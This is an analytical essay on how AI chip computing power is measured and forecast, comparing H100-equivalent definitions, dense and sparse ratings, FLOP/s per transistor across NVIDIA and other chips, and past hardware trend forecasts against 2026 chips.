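Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit rating by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, is rated at 4,614 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so a million TPUv7s are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that can't work with 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* substitutes the 16-bit rating.

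AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, defines H100-equivalents through total processing performance (TPP). In *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on computing power, Dean (2025) divides each chip's TPP by about 15,800. He excludes chips with a TPP below 4,000 and chips whose TPP is too low for their area. For single chips, however, he quotes FP16 ratings, starting from 1e15 FLOP/s for the H100. At that rate, his estimate of 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide in March 2025 comes to 1e22 FLOP/s, the total that *GATE* also cites.

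The two definitions give the same answer for any chip whose rating doubles when the bits halve. Three recent chips don't fit that pattern:

| H100-equivalents per chip | 16-bit dense | 8-bit dense | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 (in FP4) |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The reported figures for the Siyuan 590, a Chinese chip, in Epoch AI's *Methodology* don't quite agree with each other. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit value and treats it as uncertain. It estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of these chips in 2025, or 29,000 H100-equivalents at 8 bits and 38,000 at 16 bits.

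The gap is larger for Rubin, and it bears on AI 2027. Dean projected that Rubin would reach 6e15 FLOP/s in FP16, six times the H100. NVIDIA's preliminary specifications list 4e15, so his projection was 50% too high in FP16. But he defines an H100-equivalent by TPP, and by that measure Rubin equals nearly nine H100s, so the projection was too low. Under the same specifications, a million Rubins would add 4 million H100-equivalents to the world's stock if measured by FP16 and almost 9 million if measured by TPP.

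Even a consistent 8-bit scale leaves out some of what newer chips add. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are a better measure of how much training chips can do than of how many agents they can run. Dean therefore switches to memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run at once.

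### Whether short operations should count

Some computing specialists object to counting low-precision operations as FLOP at all. TechRadar's *How do these snort your coffee numbers arise* reports that one of them, Doug Eadline, compares number formats to cars. His FP64 car weighs 4,000 pounds, carries four people and gets 30 miles per gallon. His FP4 car gets 480 miles per gallon, but only because it has been stripped down to 250 pounds. Eadline adds that Frontier and Aurora, another American exascale machine, have a proven record on real applications, unlike many AI systems claimed to be exascale.

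His figures scale with the number of bits (the FP4 car has a sixteenth of the weight and 16 times the mileage), as TPP does. One could argue for a steeper discount. Multiplying two binary numbers by the schoolbook method takes one small multiplication for every pair of digits, so numbers half as long need a quarter of the work, while TPP only halves the credit. But the storage and bandwidth that numbers need do fall in proportion to their length, and memory is often what limits a chip. TPP's weighting is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't strictly measure work.

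Until 2006, US export rules rated computers by composite theoretical performance, a score in millions of theoretical operations per second that gave credit for operations on short numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that this score put systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors on a level with specialised high-performance machines that mattered more for national security. Critics also objected to how the formula treated short numbers. The scale was unsuitable for controlling exports, but measuring computation for AI is a different use.

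The case for counting short operations is that AI models now train and run on them. A weather simulation may need 64-bit accuracy, but a network that learns as well from 8-bit arithmetic doesn't benefit from longer numbers. If an 8-bit operation contributes as much to training as a 16-bit one, forecasters should count them equally, and even TPP's discount is too large. If the shorter format makes training less stable or the model worse, some discount is right, but its size has to be estimated from training results because chip specifications don't show it.

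NVIDIA's chips have moved towards shorter number formats. According to NVIDIA, its Volta generation multiplied 16-bit numbers and added up the results in 32 bits, Ampere added BF16, and Hopper (the H100's generation) added FP8. Blackwell Ultra (the GB300's generation) supports the 4-bit NVFP4 format, and NVIDIA gives Rubin separate NVFP4 ratings for training and for running models. A training rating shows that the chip can do the arithmetic, but developers may still train in a longer format.

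Developers have been slower to switch. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that BF16 was still standard in May 2025 and FP8 was just emerging, and suggested that FP8 could become the standard around 2028. Epoch AI expected 4-bit training to follow eventually, if developers could keep it stable. But it could identify the format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and many of the rest were recent and high-profile, from developers who publish few details. The early adopters it found were mostly among the largest models of their year.

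Frontier developers may therefore be well ahead of the average. Epoch AI writes in its notes on chip sales that it understands 8-bit formats are now widely used for running models and for training at major AI labs. So FP8 is the best guess for frontier training in 2026, probably with formats that use more bits for the more sensitive steps, but there is little public evidence on individual models. There is less reason to assume FP4 for training, even on chips that support it.

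Dense 8-bit ratings are thus a sensible basis for forecasting current frontier training, provided that older figures are converted to the same scale. The H100 in the earlier example performed 3.1e21 FLOP in 90 days at 16 bits. At 8 bits and the same utilisation, it would perform 6.2e21. A chart of training compute would show this as a doubling, even though the developer had bought no new hardware and each operation handled numbers half as long.

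## Converting a transistor count into peak FLOP/s

A chip's peak FLOP/s is the product of three numbers:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock rate

On NVIDIA's AI chips, the arithmetic units that matter most are tensor cores, which multiply small grids of numbers (matrices) and add up the results. NVIDIA put 640 of them in the V100, its leading chip of 2017. In 16-bit formats each does 64 multiply-adds per cycle, or 128 operations, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* lists a clock rate of 1.53 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these gives 1.25e14 FLOP/s, which is NVIDIA's rating. The same formula reproduces the ratings of the next two generations:

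| Chip | Tensor cores | 16-bit operations per core per cycle | Clock (billion cycles per second) | Dense peak (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 640 | 128 | 1.53 | 125 |
| A100 | 432 | 512 | 1.41 | 312 |
| H100 | 528 | 1,024 | 1.83 | 989 |

The A100 has a third fewer tensor cores than the V100 and a slower clock. It is still 2.5 times as fast because each core does four times as many operations per cycle (NVIDIA, 2020).

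The formula for peak FLOP/s doesn't include the transistor count. The count limits how many arithmetic units a chip can hold, but memory, control circuits and connections need transistors too, and designers decide how to divide them. Converting a transistor count into FLOP/s therefore means guessing what share of the transistors went to arithmetic, how many each arithmetic unit uses, and how fast the clock runs.

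### How much of a chip does arithmetic

The size of a unit depends heavily on the number format. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, lists circuit areas for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process. A 16-bit floating-point multiplier takes 1,640 square micrometres and an adder 1,360, for a total of 3,000. The 32-bit pair takes about 11,900, four times as much. An 8-bit integer pair takes only 318, though a real unit needs a longer adder to hold the running total.

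Halving the number of bits shrinks the arithmetic circuits by a factor of four or more, but the H100 is only twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. This is probably because the storage and wiring that supply the numbers shrink less.

Dally's area figures also give a rough estimate of the share of the H100's transistors that do 16-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit adder takes 36 square micrometres, and one made of NAND gates has 288 transistors, or eight per square micrometre. Real adders use fewer transistors, so this density is on the high side. At that density, a 16-bit multiplier and adder together have about 24,000 transistors. The H100 does 270,336 multiply-adds per cycle, so its 16-bit units would need about 6.5 billion transistors, or 8% of the chip's total. If each unit adds in 32 bits, which NVIDIA lists as an option at the same speed, the share rises to 16%.

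Caches and registers take up at least another 8%. The remaining transistors are in circuits for other formats, control, data movement and graphics, and some are unused. NVIDIA's full design for the A100 has 128 processor blocks, but the chip it sells uses only 108. The published count of 54.2 billion transistors includes the 20 unused blocks.

Control circuits use a large share of a processor's energy when each instruction does little arithmetic. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a single 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5. A tensor-core instruction has the same overhead but uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic. For a general-purpose ARM processor core, Dally gives 250 picojoules per instruction, of which a 16-bit whole-number addition accounts for 0.032. He adds that area is proportional to energy,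 so most of the silicon in such a core is also used for control rather than arithmetic.

Heat limits clock rate. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Sweeping Changes for Leading-Edge Chip Architectures*, designers could no longer simply raise the clock beyond about 3 billion cycles per second because chips couldn't shed the heat. NVIDIA's peak ratings assume the boost clock, which may be optimistic. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) used the lower base clock for some 4,000 products because chips can't run at boost speed continuously.

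The two H100 versions have the same transistor count but different peak FLOP/s, partly because their power limits differ. NVIDIA's launch specifications limit the slower version to 350 watts and the faster one to 700. The slower version has 14% fewer working blocks and a 20% lower peak, which implies that its clock is about 7% slower.

### FLOP/s per transistor in eight chips

The table gives peak FLOP/s per transistor for 32-bit operations on ordinary arithmetic units and for dense 16-bit operations. For NVIDIA's chips, the 16-bit figures are for the tensor cores.

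| Chip | Transistors (billions) | FP32 peak (trillion FLOP/s) | FP32 FLOP/s per transistor | 16-bit dense peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 16-bit FLOP/s per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera (general-purpose) | 227 | about 13 | about 57 | – | – |
| Apple M1 (laptop) | 16 | 2.6 | 160 | – | – |
| Cerebras WSE-2 (wafer-scale) | 2,600 | – | – | about 5,000 | about 1,900 |
| NVIDIA V100 | 21.1 | 15.7 | 740 | 125 | 5,900 |
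| NVIDIA A100 | 54.2 | 19.5 | 360 | 312 | 5,800 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 | 67 | 840 | 989 | 12,400 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 208 | 80 | 380 | 2,500 | 12,000 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 336 | 130 | 390 | 4,000 | 11,900 |

Most of the peak FLOP/s figures are manufacturers' ratings. The V100's transistor count comes from the hardware news site Wccftech, and Rubin's comes from NVIDIA. The GB300's is the figure that Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) gives for the Blackwell generation. The M1's peak is for its graphics unit alone, although its transistor count covers the whole chip.

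Vera, the general-purpose processor that accompanies Rubin, has 227 billion transistors according to Wccftech. Transistor counts for such processors are hard to find, and Sun and colleagues note that Intel stopped publishing them several years before their study. Vera's 32-bit peak of 13 trillion FLOP/s is an estimate. It is a tenth of Rubin's rating, because Sun and colleagues found that a general-purpose processor's 32-bit peak was usually about a tenth that of a graphics processor (GPU), the family NVIDIA's AI chips belong to. The estimate could be several times too low, since they also found one server processor with more than half the V100's 32-bit speed.

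A fixed ratio of peak FLOP/s to transistors is unreliable across different kinds of chip. The H100's 16-bit ratio is about 200 times Vera's 32-bit ratio. Comparing only 32-bit ratios narrows the gap to about 15 times, so tensor cores and shorter number formats account for much of the difference. A forecaster who knew only that a chip had 100 billion transistors could use these ratios to justify any estimate from 6e12 to 1.2e15 FLOP/s.

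Cerebras's WSE-2 is a single chip the size of a dinner plate, cut from a whole silicon wafer. Its 16-bit ratio is less than a sixth of the H100's, mainly because it keeps its working memory on the chip. Cerebras gives it 40 gigabytes, which at six transistors per bit takes about 1.9 trillion transistors, or three quarters of the total. Without these, the ratio would be about 7,400, between the A100's and the H100's. (The peak of 5e15 FLOP/s comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*.)

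The Groq 3, which NVIDIA sells alongside Rubin for running AI models, also has a lot of on-chip memory, about 500 megabytes according to the industry site Hashrate Index. That much memory would take 24 billion transistors, more than an entire V100 has. The chip can read it at about 80 trillion bytes per second, compared with 22 trillion for Rubin's separate memory chips. Those transistors make real jobs run faster without adding to peak FLOP/s.

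For most of NVIDIA's chips, multiplying the transistor count by the previous chip's ratio of 16-bit FLOP/s to transistors predicts peak 16-bit performance well. This method gives 321 trillion FLOP/s for the A100, 2,570 trillion for the GB300 and 4,040 trillion for Rubin, all within 3% of the dense ratings. But it gives only 460 trillion for the H100, less than half the actual figure. It also fails for the V100, the first of these chips with tensor cores. The P100 before it had 15.3 billion transistors and a 16-bit peak of 21 trillion FLOP/s, so the method predicts 29 trillion for the V100 instead of 125 trillion.

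The method does worse with 8-bit numbers. The GB300's 8-bit ratio of 24,000 implies 8.1e15 FLOP/s for Rubin, but NVIDIA rates it at 17.5e15. NVIDIA says Rubin's tensor cores do twice as much work per cycle as Blackwell's. This gain seems to apply to the shorter formats, since the 16-bit rating has grown only about as much as the transistor count. Rubin's ratio is 52,000 in dense FP8 and 104,000 in dense FP4.

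A fixed ratio of peak FLOP/s to transistors is therefore safe only between chips of the same kind, with similar arithmetic units and the same number format. For an AI chip whose design isn't yet known, an error of a factor of two is quite likely, and a new kind of arithmetic unit can raise the error to a factor of four. An estimate based on another kind of chip can be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

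### Two doublings, one of them sparse

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, gives 5,900, 12,000 and 25,000 FLOP/s per transistor for the V100, A100 and H100. On these figures, the ratio doubled in each generation. The first is a dense rating and the other two are sparse, as the totals for eight-chip servers confirm:

| Eight-chip server | V100 | A100 | H100 |
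|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1.69e11 | 4.32e11 | 6.40e11 |
| Published FLOP/s | 1.0e15 | 5.0e15 | 1.6e16 |
| Eight times the chip's dense 16-bit rating | 1.0e15 | 2.5e15 | 7.9e15 |
| Eight times the chip's sparse 16-bit rating | none | 5.0e15 | 1.6e16 |
| Published FLOP/s per transistor | 5,900 | 12,000 | 25,000 |
| Dense FLOP/s per transistor | 5,900 | 5,800 | 12,400 |

With dense ratings, peak FLOP/s per transistor fell by about 3% from the V100 to the A100 instead of rising. The gain from the A100 to the H100 is unchanged, because the paper uses sparse ratings for both chips. Across both generations, the ratio rose by a factor of 2.1 rather than 4.2.

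The mistake is easy to make because the V100 has no sparse rating and NVIDIA advertises its newer servers with sparse figures. Dally's slides list the H100 server at 3.2e16 FLOP/s, a sparse FP8 figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided that figure and used 16-bit formats throughout, so they corrected for the number format but not for sparsity.

The correction weakens the paper's claim that progress slowed from the V100 to the A100 to the H100. In the published table, FLOP/s per dollar rose by a factor of 4.1 and then 2.1. On dense ratings, it roughly doubled both times, and growth in FLOP/s per watt sped up, from a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The paper's transistor figures still show a slowdown, because transistors per dollar doubled in the first step and then stopped rising.

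The doubling of peak FLOP/s from assuming sparsity doesn't affect the paper's main hardware forecast. The paper takes the 2.1-fold gain in FLOP/s per dollar from the A100 to the H100, about 27% per year, and extends it for 15 years to get a 38-fold improvement. Both chips' FLOP/s figures assume sparsity, so the doubling cancels out and the rate is right. The doubling doesn't affect the cost estimates either, because the paper uses about 1e15 FLOP/s of useful computation for the H100's present speed, which is close to the dense peak.

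The forecast of better chip design is more sensitive to the assumed clock speed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat the A100-to-H100 gain as the product of three increases, about 50% from denser transistors, 40% from a faster clock and 50% from better design, measured as operations per transistor per cycle. They use a clock of 1.98 billion cycles per second for the H100, but NVIDIA's rating implies 1.83 billion. The lower figure reduces the clock's contribution to 30% and raises the contribution from design to 66%. The headline of Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* also gives 30% for the clock.

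The paper calculates that design gains of 50% every three years would give a roughly sevenfold improvement over 15 years if they continued, though it expects them to slow. It bases that pace partly on an apparent doubling of FLOP/s per transistor in each of the last two generations. But on dense ratings, operations per transistor per cycle rose by 5% from the V100 to the A100 and by 66% from the A100 to the H100, an average of 32% per generation. Five more generations at that pace would give a fourfold improvement. The difference between fourfold and sevenfold matters less than it first seems, because the paper's overall range for FLOP/s per dollar is 10 to 100 times. The 32% average is also weak evidence, because it comes from two very different increases.

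The correction also makes the H100 look less efficient. The paper estimates that the chip uses about 80,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation per cycle, and suggests that a number this large might have room to fall. With dense throughput, the number is 148,000. Most of those transistors do something other than arithmetic, so the higher number doesn't measure waste, but it does leave designers more room to shift transistors into arithmetic.

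A comparison with Google's TPU v4 probably has the same flaw. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe that chip as essentially half of an A100, with about the same efficiency per transistor, and see this as a sign that designers may be running out of clever ideas. Google rates the TPU v4 at 275 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, which is 44% of the A100's sparse rating but 88% of its dense one. If the paper used the sparse rating here too, the TPU v4 got nearly twice as many dense FLOP/s per transistor as the A100, and the two designs hadn't converged in efficiency.

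Reports on new chips still mix dense and sparse ratings. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) puts Rubin's 4-bit speed at 5e16 FLOP/s and Blackwell's at up to 1e16, a fivefold gain. NVIDIA labels Rubin's figure as sparse, but Blackwell's matches its dense rating. Rubin's dense rating is 3.5e16, so the gain between dense ratings is 3.5 times, or 2.2 times per transistor. Sparse ratings may be a better guide to how fast Rubin runs models than they were for the A100, since NVIDIA says Rubin can put some intermediate results into the required pattern as it works, but they still need to be compared with other sparse ratings.

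### Dally's thousandfold gain

At Hot Chips, an annual chip-design conference, Dally presented a breakdown of where NVIDIA's gains had come from. His chart of single-chip speed for running AI models starts in 2012 with the K20X, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with the H100 at 4,000 trillion, about a thousand times as many. He attributed the increase to four sources:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Equivalent doublings |
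|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Specialised instructions, including those for tensor cores | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |

The factors multiply to 1,000. Manufacturing supplied just over one of the ten doublings, and the other three sources alone multiply to 400. StatNano (2023), reposting IEEE Spectrum's report on the talk, quotes Dally: "the biggest gain we got was from better number representation". NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* contrasts these sources of improvement with those of a generation earlier, when engineers relied mostly on the physics of smaller and faster chips.

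The breakdown understates how much the other gains depended on manufacturing. NVIDIA's largest chips went from 7.1 billion transistors in the K20X's generation to 80 billion in the H100, an 11-fold increase that came mainly from smaller transistors. Designers used many of the added transistors to build tensor cores, and Dally counts the resulting speedup under specialised instructions. By his figures for circuit area, the H100's 16-bit multipliers and adders would cover about 811 square millimetres in a 45-nanometre process, nearly the area of the whole chip (814 square millimetres). If NVIDIA had stayed with its 2012 factories, its chips would therefore probably have been slower by much more than the breakdown's factor of 2.5.

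The breakdown also has no separate entries for power and clock rate. The H100 uses up to 700 watts, while Sun and colleagues put the top GPUs of the early 2010s at around 300. They also found that the increase in clock rate, from about 600 million cycles per second to 1.8 billion, was the most important reason GPUs had improved by 2019. Dally may have included clock rate under manufacturing. The two accounts differ partly because Sun and colleagues compared GPUs by their 32-bit and 64-bit speeds, which leaves out the shorter formats that Dally credits most.

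Transistor counts tracked speed fairly well over this period when the number format was held fixed. From the K20X to the H100, ordinary 32-bit speed rose by a factor of 17 and the transistor count by a factor of 11, so FLOP/s per transistor rose only from about 555 to 840. In the units of Dally's chart, it rose from 555 to 50,000. A forecaster in 2012 who knew the H100's transistor count and applied the K20X's ratio would have predicted 44 trillion FLOP/s, which is about two thirds of the H100's 32-bit rating but only about 1/45 of its dense 8-bit rating.

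## Extending a hardware trend into the future

A forecast for a future year needs a growth rate as well as a conversion factor. Transistor counts can fit past performance closely and still give the wrong growth rate, because designers keep changing how they use the transistors. The relationship between transistor counts and performance has changed twice since 2000. In the mid-2000s, the performance of general-purpose processors began to grow more slowly than their transistor counts. Since then, the performance of AI chips has grown much faster than their transistor counts.

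### The end of rising clock rates

Until the early 2000s, each generation of processors was faster than the last for two reasons. It had about twice as many transistors, which added about 40% to speed under Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a single processor's speed grows with the square root of its transistor count. The smaller transistors also switched about 40% faster, which allowed a higher clock rate. Together these gains nearly doubled performance (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96), so performance grew about as fast as the transistor count, even though the extra transistors accounted for only one of the gains.

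The other gain depended on falling voltages. The power a circuit uses is proportional to C × V² × F, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move per volt), V is the voltage and F is the clock rate. Suppose transistors shrink to 70% of their former length and width. Each takes up half the area, its capacitance falls to 70%, and its clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage also falls to 70%, each transistor uses half as much power, and the chip gives off the same heat per square millimetre as before. If the voltage doesn't fall, the heat per square millimetre doubles.

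Horowitz (2014) explains that voltages could not keep falling because transistors had begun to leak too much current. Processors had also reached about 100 watts, the most that a cheap heatsink and a fan quiet enough for an office could cool. Designers lowered clock rates and put several processors on each chip. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also names power as the main reason clock rates stalled. Extra processors help only with work that a program can divide among them. If 1% of a program's running time can't be divided, 64 processors run it about 39 times as fast as one.

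Transistor counts went on doubling about every two years, or 41% per year. Thompson (2020) gives these growth rates for processor performance:

| Period | Growth in performance per year |
|---|---|
| 1994–2003 | 52% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% |
| 2011–2015 | 12% |
| 2015–2018 | 4% |

A forecaster in 2003 who extended the 52% rate to 2018 would have predicted a gain of about 530 times. The table implies a gain of about nine times, so the forecast would have been nearly 60 times too high. Using the growth in transistor counts instead would have given a gain of about 170 times, still 18 times too high.

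The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) finds a milder slowdown. It tracks desktop computers on a benchmark of whole-number arithmetic, where performance grew 26% per year in the 1990s, 14% after 2000 and 10.5% since 2017. The average desktop became ten times faster in the decade after 1992, but the next tenfold increase took about 20 years. The early rates are probably lower than Thompson's because they describe average machines rather than leading ones. In both sets of figures, performance has grown much more slowly than transistor counts since 2003.

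Clock rates are an even worse basis for projection. They rose from 25 million cycles per second in 1985 to 3 billion in 2002, and Thompson calculates that at the same pace, a chip in 2018 would have run at about 270 billion. The actual chip he compares it with has six processors running at 4 billion. Even added together, their clock rates come to only 24 billion, less than a tenth of the projection.

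The semiconductor industry's own experts missed the stall in clock rates at first. Before 2007, editions of their shared technology roadmap had on-chip clock rates growing by about 17% per year. The 2007 edition cut the long-range rate to about 8%, citing power. The roadmap's figures were targets, some of them marked as having no known solution, but other people used them as data. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* gives the sources for a chart in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a book that forecasts superhuman AI from trends in computing. The chart's values for 1976 to 1999 come from a study of personal computers, but those for 2001 to 2016 come from the roadmap's 2002 update. More than a third of the period on the chart was therefore a projection made shortly before clock rates stalled.

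### AI chips and their transistor counts

On AI chips, performance has grown faster than transistor counts. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and thousands of arithmetic units can share that work, so designers could turn extra transistors directly into extra operations. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of posts on forecasting, argued that Moore's law is a useful guide to performance only within one era of chip design, because a change of architecture can make performance grow much faster than transistor counts. The series therefore warned against attributing all growth in AI training compute beyond Moore's law to higher spending.

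Two of NVIDIA's leading chips, the K20X from 2012 and the Rubin, now on sale, show the gap. The K20X had no faster mode for numbers shorter than 32 bits, so its 32-bit speed is the starting point for all three formats. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s.

| Measure | K20X (2012) | Rubin (2026) | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 7.1 billion | 336 billion | 47 times | 32% |
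| FP32 on ordinary units | 3.94 | 130 | 33 times | 28% |
| 16-bit dense | 3.94 | 4,000 | 1,000 times | 64% |
| 8-bit dense | 3.94 | 17,500 | 4,400 times | 82% |

The transistor count would have given a good estimate of the gain in FP32, though slightly too high, but it understates the gain in the 8-bit format by a factor of more than 90.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips used for AI and finds that FP32 performance doubled every 2.3 years, or grew about 35% per year. Compared with FP32, chips were on average eight times faster when using 16-bit numbers on matrix units and 13 times faster when using 8-bit integers. At the FP32 growth rate, an eightfold gain would have taken about seven years and a 13-fold gain about eight and a half.

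The underlying growth rate is uncertain. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates that 16-bit performance grows 36% per year, not counting the additional gains from matrix units and AI number formats. When Epoch AI announced its hardware database, it reported growth of only about 20% per year in raw operations per second, though that figure may cover a different set of chips or formats. Over ten years, 36% annual growth multiplies performance by about 22, while 20% growth multiplies it by about 6.

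FP32 trends can mislead even people who know about the faster formats. *Trends in GPU price-performance* led one of its authors to believe that computation was growing more slowly than people thought. He wrote in a later note that he now thinks effective computation is growing faster than Moore's law, because FP32 is "just not the right thing to look at in modern ML". He said the team had known this when they wrote the paper.

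However, extending the 64% or 82% rate would also be a mistake, because much of the gain came from a few design changes. Since the H100 of 2022, transistor counts and dense 16-bit performance have both grown about fourfold, or 42 to 43% per year. The 8-bit rating grew nearly ninefold in that time, because NVIDIA gave the shorter formats an additional boost in Rubin. Chip designers can't keep shortening the numbers for long, since going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings and two more would leave a single bit.

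### Epoch AI's model of GPU performance

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) uses hardware features to project the peak FP32 performance of a GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, excluding tensor cores. It draws on the specifications of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, taken from Sun and colleagues' dataset. Most are general GPUs that developers don't commonly use to train AI.

The researchers began with 21 features that could plausibly affect performance. They dropped those only weakly correlated with FLOP/s, leaving 16, and then those that didn't change steadily over time, leaving nine. Finally, they removed three for causal reasons. One was the transistor count, which they regarded as a result of smaller transistors and so largely a duplicate of process size, the "5 nm" or "7 nm" in the name of a manufacturing process.

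This is a slightly odd reason to drop the transistor count, which is more directly tied to performance than process size is. Smaller transistors raise performance mainly by letting designers fit more of them on a chip. The count also reflects growth in chip size, which process size does not. Still, dropping it probably did little harm to the fit, because the number of cores (GPU makers' name for these ordinary arithmetic units) already contained most of the same information. The number of cores doubled every 2.70 years and the number of transistors every 2.68.

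The next table shows how well the six remaining features predict FP32 performance. An r-squared of 1 would mean a feature accounts for all the variation in performance between chips.

| Predictor | r-squared |
|---|---|
| Number of cores | 0.94 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.80 |
| Memory size | 0.73 |
| Memory clock rate | 0.57 |
| Process size | 0.51 |
| GPU clock rate | 0.48 |
| Cores and process size | 0.95 |
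| All six | 0.97 |

Epoch AI chose the model with cores and process size, using a criterion that penalises extra features. The comparison was somewhat unfair to models that include clock rate, since that figure was missing for roughly half the chips. The chosen model is:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because a GPU's rated peak is by definition proportional to its core count and clock rate. The formula leaves out clock rate, but process size probably stands in for it, since newer processes allow faster clocks. On the study's trend, process size fell from about 79 nm in 2006 to 9 nm in 2021. The formula implies that this would raise performance 2.4-fold for a given number of cores. Sun and colleagues found that GPU clock rates roughly tripled over nearly the same period.

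The formula still works reasonably well on NVIDIA's Rubin chip, which is five years newer than the formula's data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists 224 processor blocks for the chip. If each block has 128 cores, as in the H100, the chip has 28,672 cores. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists a 3 nm process. With those inputs, the formula predicts 94 trillion FLOP/s, 28% below NVIDIA's rating of 130 trillion.

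Predicting the inputs is the harder part. Time accounts for 88% of the variation in process size but only 41% of the variation in core counts, and core count matters far more for performance. For top GPUs, Epoch AI fitted trends to the smallest process sizes and the largest core counts of each period, then stopped each trend at a limit.

The first limit is on transistor size. Epoch AI took 0.7 nm as a hard boundary because researchers built a prototype transistor with a part that thin in 2020, and a silicon atom is not much smaller. Manufacturers may have to stop shrinking transistors before that point, so the model draws the limit from a distribution with a median of about 1.5 nm and most values below 3 nm.

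The second limit is the minimum number of transistors per core. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can add cores to a chip of the same size only by using fewer transistors in each core. GPUs in the dataset ranged from 600,000 to 40 million transistors per core, and those used for large AI experiments had at least about 2.5 million. The model assumes a limit around the lower end of this range, with a median of 1.35 million.

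Epoch AI ran the projection 1,000 times with different limits and core trends. In the median run, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and designers run out of ways to add cores in 2033. Performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s in FP32.

The predicted ceiling on GPU performance depends partly on which past trend the model extends, as well as on physical limits. When Epoch AI applied the same method to the median GPU, predicted performance levelled off later and higher than for top GPUs, at 3e14 to 5e15 FLOP/s, even though ordinary chips can't have a higher physical limit than the best ones. Epoch AI attributed the difference to the steeper past trend for ordinary chips and sensibly trusted its forecast for top GPUs more.

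### The forecast and the chips of 2026

Two leading AI chips on sale in late 2026 already fall within the predicted FP32 range. AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026. The table gives both chips' ratings in trillions of FLOP/s, dense where makers distinguish:

| Chip | FP32 on ordinary units | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 130 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| AMD MI455X | 315 | 5,000 | 20,100 | 40,300 |
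| Predicted ceiling | 100–1,000 | not covered | not covered | not covered |

The forecast has not failed within its scope, but it hasn't had a real test yet, because its main claim is that FP32 performance will stop growing, and the earliest date for that is 2027. The highest FP32 rating among AI chips in Epoch AI's 2023 survey was about 90 trillion FLOP/s. At the model's pace for top GPUs, a doubling every 2.69 years, the best chip of mid-2026 would reach about 180 trillion. Rubin is below that figure and the MI455X is well above it. If the MI455X's successors keep to the same pace, they will reach 1e15 FLOP/s in early 2031. If a chip went well past that level, the predicted ceiling would be too low.

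The forecast is of very little use for predicting AI performance. In the 8-bit format, Rubin is already 17.5 times faster than the top of the predicted range and 175 times faster than the bottom. The H100 reached 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits in 2022, the year the forecast came out. It would be unfair to count these figures against the forecast, because Epoch AI stated in its description of the model that it excluded tensor cores. But Epoch AI wrote in the summary that "GPU progress will stop roughly between 2027 and 2035", and someone who reads only the summary could easily take this as a limit on AI hardware.

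Even the label "FP32" can mislead, because a chip can have two different FP32 ratings. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* lists 130 trillion FLOP/s for Rubin on ordinary units but 400 trillion for FP32 matrix multiplication. The MI455X is rated at 315 trillion for both. For Rubin, the 130 trillion figure is the right one for testing the model.

The model's assumption that designers who run short of transistors will build smaller cores has held up less well. The assumed limit is around 1.35 million transistors per core, but NVIDIA has moved away from it, going from 4.7 million in the H100 to about 11.7 million in Rubin. The extra transistors went into tensor cores and other circuits. AMD's chip has 320 billion transistors, slightly fewer than Rubin, but it is 2.4 times faster in FP32. Its FP32 rating implies about 65,600 cores, with 4.9 million transistors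 each.

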